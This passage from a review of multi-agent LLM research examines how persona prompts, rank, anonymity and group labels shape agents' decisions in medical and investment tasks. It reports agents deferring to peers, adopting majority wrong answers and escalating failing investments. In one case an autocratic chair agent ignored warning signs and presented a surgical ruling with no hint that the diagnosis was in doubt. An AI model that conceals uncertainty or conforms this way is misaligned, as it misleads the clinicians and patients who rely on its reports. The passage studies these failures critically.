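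One chair was given no style, while the others were told to be consultative, autocratic or avoidant. Each chair ruled three times on every case, making 240 runs.

| | No persona | Consultative | Autocratic | Avoidant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruled to operate now | 57% | 52% | 93% | 2% |
| Cases in which all three runs agreed | 50% | 40% | 85% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 25% | 25% | 81% | 86% |
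| Fleiss' kappa | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

Bai and colleagues define bias as a shift away from the rulings of the chair without a persona. The autocratic chair was biased 37 percentage points towards operating now, and the avoidant chair 55 points against it. The consultative chair's 5-point difference could easily be chance. Nobody knows the right ruling for each case, so a shift is not necessarily a mistake. The personas also changed the timing of surgery more than the choice to have it. Even the avoidant chair chose surgery in 88% of its rulings, mostly after further tests.

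Noise is the share of cases in which the three runs did not all end in the same ruling. It fell from 50% without a persona to 15% under the autocratic chair and 10% under the avoidant one. That looks like greater reliability, but a chair that orders surgery for almost everyone will naturally agree with itself. The autocratic chair ruled to operate now in 56 of its 60 runs and to do more tests in the other 4. If those rulings had fallen on the cases at random, the chance of three matching rulings would be:

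(56/60)³ + (4/60)³ ≈ 0.81

The observed figure was 85%, barely higher than 81%. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance like Cohen's kappa but allows more than two sets of judgements, did not rise either. The kappas are very uncertain with only 20 cases, so the comparison with 81% is better evidence.

One patient was a 75-year-old man with worsening balance. He had narrowing in his neck and signs of a build-up of fluid in the brain, which could also explain his symptoms. The chair without a persona reached a different ruling in each run. The autocratic chair chose neck surgery all three times and never mentioned the fluid, so someone reading only its rulings would have had no sign that the diagnosis was in doubt. The patient's real doctors also operated on his neck, but his walking kept getting worse over the following year, and they then put in a shunt to drain the fluid.

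### How much the prompts demanded

The autocratic chair's prompt includes an instruction to reject objections briskly and the line "you do not change your conclusion". The deputy's prompt includes instructions to offer a single option and "blunt the edges of your disagreement". The deputy was following these instructions when its objections fell from 3.4 per run to 1.0. A prompt that only names an agent Radiologist includes no such instructions.

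Bai and colleagues therefore wrote a second version that describes only the chair's personality. The autocratic chair is told, for example, that its self-esteem depends on being right, but nothing about surgery, tests or how to run the meeting. It decided to operate immediately in 77.5% of runs, which preserves 57% of the original effect. The avoidant chair kept 76% of its effect. Direct orders therefore explain a good part of the results but not all of them. Even this version gives some guidance, since it describes the chair as tending to stop weighing evidence once it has formed a view.

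Some behaviour did disappear when the orders were removed. The autocratic chair left 71.8% of the neurologist's warning signs unaddressed when it had orders and 50.1% when it had only a personality, compared with 50.0% for a chair with no persona. The experiment's closest test of whether an agent defers without being told to found little effect. The deputy, told only that the chair might take disagreement as a personal challenge, raised 3.0 objections per run instead of 3.4, a difference that could be chance.

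All four chairs had the same rank, so the experiment shows how much the deciding agent's character matters, but much less about how a title affects the other agents. The deputy's prompt changed together with the chair's, so the effects can only be attributed to the pair. The autocratic chair with orders also ruled in the first round every time, so there were no later rounds in which deference could grow. In a system such as MedAgents, the separate decision-maker plays the same role as the chair, and its prompt could tilt every final answer even if the experts never deferred to one another.

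### Equal partners or a vice-president

Removing rank can make a group's decisions worse. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, studied escalation of commitment, the tendency to keep investing in a failing project because one has already invested in it. They used OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025. In their scenario, a company has invested $10 million in one of its two divisions. Five years later, an executive has to divide another $20 million between them.

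When the model decided alone, it pulled back instead of escalating. If it had made the first investment itself and the division then did badly, it gave that division $4.65 million on average and never more than $8 million.

The researchers then ran the bad-outcome scenario 500 times with two agents, which exchanged three rounds of messages before the decision. In 251 runs, the agents were equal partners who decided jointly, and they escalated in 249 (99.2%). In the other 249 runs, a vice-president made the decision and the second agent only advised, and the vice-president escalated in 115 (46.2%).

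Rank therefore more than halved the rate of escalation. Both pairs still seem to have done worse than the lone investor, which never gave the failing division as much as half the money. The comparison is rough because the prompts differed and the lone investor did not reconsider its decision over three rounds.

It is also unclear whether equal rank itself caused the harm. The partners had to reach a joint decision, while the vice-president could decide alone. In Carro and colleagues' judging panels, requiring consensus roughly doubled the rate at which minority judges gave way. A test with two partners who have equal titles, only one of whom makes the final decision, would separate the effect of rank from that of the decision rule.

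The published amounts contain an error. For each arrangement, the average share of money going to one division is the same as the escalation rate (0.462 and 0.992). Those two figures would average about 0.73, but the paper gives an overall average of 0.487. The paper's statistical test can be reproduced from the escalation counts, so they are more trustworthy than the amounts.

Barkett and colleagues recorded only the final allocation, which can't show whether the agents grew more committed with each message. They also didn't measure how often the adviser gave way to the vice-president. Their result still suggests that a developer who removes the titles from a medical team should check how the agents behave without them, since two agents of equal rank can reinforce each other's mistakes.

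### Weighing one's own answer against a peer's

Anonymity removes more than the effect of rank, because an agent may also treat its own answers differently from other agents' answers. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, model this effect and measure it by hiding who wrote each answer.

In their model, an agent has some support for each possible answer and picks an answer with probability proportional to that support. After reading the previous round, it adds one weight to the support for its own previous answer and another to the support for its peer's. This is a Bayesian update with earlier answers as evidence, except that the weights can depend on which agent gave each answer.

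Suppose the Internist has 3 units of support for B and 2 for A. It answered B and its peer answered A. If it gives its own answer a weight of 1 and its peer's a weight of 4, it now has 4 units for B and 6 for A, so it has a 60% chance of switching to A.

The measure starts from the gap between these two probabilities:

gap = (support for the peer's answer − support for own answer + peer's weight − own weight) / total support after the update

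Here the gap is (2 − 3 + 4 − 1) / 10 = 0.2. If the prompt instead lists both answers without revealing which one is the Internist's, the Internist has no basis for favouring either, so each gets a weight of 2.5. The weights then total 5.5 for B and 4.5 for A, and the gap is −0.1.

The Identity Bias Coefficient is the gap in an ordinary debate minus the gap in an anonymous one, here 0.2 − (−0.1) = 0.3. A positive value means the agent gives its peer's answer extra weight because it came from a peer, and a negative value means it favours its own. The subtraction isolates the difference between the weights only if anonymity leaves their sum unchanged, as it does in this example.

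To measure the coefficient, the researchers ran debates between five copies of a model in which each agent read one peer. These are the results after one round on medical questions from the MMLU benchmark:

| Model | Gap, ordinary debate | Gap, anonymous debate | Identity Bias Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.151 | −0.157 | 0.307 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.082 | −0.067 | −0.015 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.435 | 0.027 | 0.408 |
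| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.608 | 0.024 | 0.584 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.236 | 0.036 | 0.200 |

In ordinary debates, the larger Qwen model adopted its peer's answer in 80.0% of disagreements and kept its own in 19.2%. When the debates were anonymous, it adopted its peer's answer in 51.2% and kept its own in 48.8%. Across four benchmarks, the coefficient was positive in 18 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark.

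Identical agents reading an anonymous pair of answers can't tell which is theirs, so the anonymous gap should be 0 apart from chance. Llama's gap is −0.157, which shows how far chance can move it and accounts for half of that model's coefficient. The results for the two Qwen models are too large to explain this way.

The difference between the prompts is a more serious problem. In the ordinary debate, an agent reads its own opinion first and then has to respond "Based on the following other agents' opinions". In the anonymous version, it responds based on all the opinions, which appear in random order. The ordinary wording comes close to an instruction to follow the peer, whose answer also always appears last. Some of the measured bias may therefore come from wording and order rather than from identity. A fairer test would use the anonymous prompt in both conditions and add only the labels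 "yours" and "another agent's" to the ordinary one.

### A second round, and more peers

Choi, Zhu and Li also measured the coefficient after a second round and found that it consistently rose. In their model, it would fall if the weights stayed fixed, because support accumulates. The Internist in the example would have 15 units of support after the second round, so the coefficient would drop from 3/10 to 3/15. At face value, the rise means that the extra weight agents give their peers grows as the debate continues.

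This is some of the more direct evidence of growing deference, because the measure uses only agents that still disagree and compares them with an anonymous control. But the two debates diverge after the first round, so agents that still disagree after an ordinary round may face different questions, or hold different answers, from those that still disagree after an anonymous one. Giving both conditions the same first-round transcript would avoid this. Two rounds are also too few to show whether the rise continues, and the experiment measures deference to peers rather than to an authority.

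Anonymity can't remove the influence of several peers agreeing. If four anonymous peers all answer A, and every answer has a weight of 1, the Internist ends up with 6 units for A and 4 for B, the same result as when it overvalued one peer. In tests with Qwen2.5 7B, the coefficient was smaller when an agent faced four dissenting peers instead of one, so less of the total pull depended on knowing who wrote each answer.

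With anonymity, Qwen2.5 32B agents answering the medical questions gave up a right answer for a peer's wrong one 64.3% less often, but gave up a wrong answer for a peer's right one only 14.9% less often. Group accuracy nevertheless stayed about the same in the models tested.

### Blue, green and human peers

Group labels can make an agent more or less likely to follow its peers. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested 12 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on questions that each model had already answered correctly alone. Each model then saw seven scripted peers give the same wrong answer, with no reasons. The peers were either unlabeled or labeled as members of the model's own group or a different one. The groups were AI and human, the model's own family and GPT, or simply Blue and Green.

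| Source of the wrong answer | Adopted it when answering directly | Adopted it after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Peers with no group label | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| The model's own group | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Another group | 7.6% | 5.6% |

The meaningless colour labels produced the largest drop. Models assigned to Blue followed a Green majority in 4.2% of cases. They followed human majorities in 11.8% of cases, which was not clearly less often than they followed peers with no label. When models reasoned before answering, the average differences between groups were no longer statistically significant.

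Removing labels would therefore keep a model from trusting its own group too much, but would also make it more likely to accept wrong answers that it would have discounted if they were labeled as coming from another group. Discounting those answers always helped in this experiment because the majority was always wrong. If the majority were correct, discounting its answers could make a model reject good advice.

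One correct peer didn't reliably help either. When six peers from the model's own group were wrong and one from another group was right, the model adopted the wrong answer in 21.4% of cases, more often than when all seven were wrong. A correct peer from the same group as the other six made almost no difference. A system with agents from several companies could have this problem if it tells each agent which model wrote a message.

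Soffer and colleagues also tested a label closer to an expert title. Describing the wrong peers as "safety-aligned" raised the rate from 13.3% to 19.6%, while describing them as not safety-aligned lowered it to 6.2%. The models could not check this credential, and it had nothing to do with the questions.

Model size had no clear effect. Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest of the 12 models, followed unlabelled peers in 40.8% of cases, while none of the others exceeded 16.9%. Without that model, the average would be about 10.8% instead of 13.3%. It also followed peers less often when they had any group label, including its own group's, contrary to the general pattern for own-group labels. One unusual small model doesn't establish a trend, and the Identity Bias Coefficients are mixed. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model had a higher coefficient than the 7-billion one on the medical questions but a lower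 one on the other three benchmarks.

Soffer and colleagues gave each model only one chance to respond. Labels can influence an answer before any discussion, but this experiment can't show whether their influence grows with repetition.

### When a title carries information

Anonymity has a price if a label tells agents who is more likely to be right. Suppose three agents answer a question with two options. A specialist is right 90% of the time, the other two are right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If everyone follows the specialist, the team is right 90% of the time. If anonymity leads them to decide by majority vote, the figure is:

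0.9 × 0.84 + 0.1 × 0.36 ≈ 0.79

The first part covers cases where the specialist and at least one other agent are right. The second covers cases where the other two outvote a mistaken specialist. This team does 11 percentage points worse when the title is hidden. Following the specialist would beat the vote only if the specialist were right more than about 69% of the time.

If all three agents are right 80% of the time, however, following one of them gives 80% accuracy, while a majority vote gives almost 90%. The title then does harm by drawing attention to one of three equally good opinions. Copies of the same model make many of the same mistakes, so a real vote would gain less.

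Choi, Zhu and Li tested whether anonymity hides useful expertise, using agents named Doctor and Assistant that both ran on Qwen2.5 7B. Anonymity reduced the rate at which other agents adopted the Doctor's answer from 52.2% to 34.8%, and the Assistant's from 64.3% to 42.9%, a relative drop of a third in both cases. The agents had not favoured the Doctor even before anonymity, and each persona alone was right about 80% of the time, so there was no real expertise to hide.

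The test may also have been too weak to detect a downside. The rates match 12 and then 8 of 23 cases for the Doctor, and 9 and then 6 of 14 for the Assistant, which suggests the samples were very small. The published debate prompt also labels a peer's answer "Agent Opinion 1", so unless the researchers changed it for this test, agents couldn't see that they were reading a Doctor's answer.

Medical systems in which every agent runs on the same model and reads the same case are closer to the team of equals, so hiding titles should do them little harm. It may not conceal roles well, though, because an agent that writes at length about an ultrasound is easily recognised as the Radiologist. Hiding titles would do more harm if only the Radiologist had seen the images, but a system could still mark a message as coming from an agent that has examined the scan.
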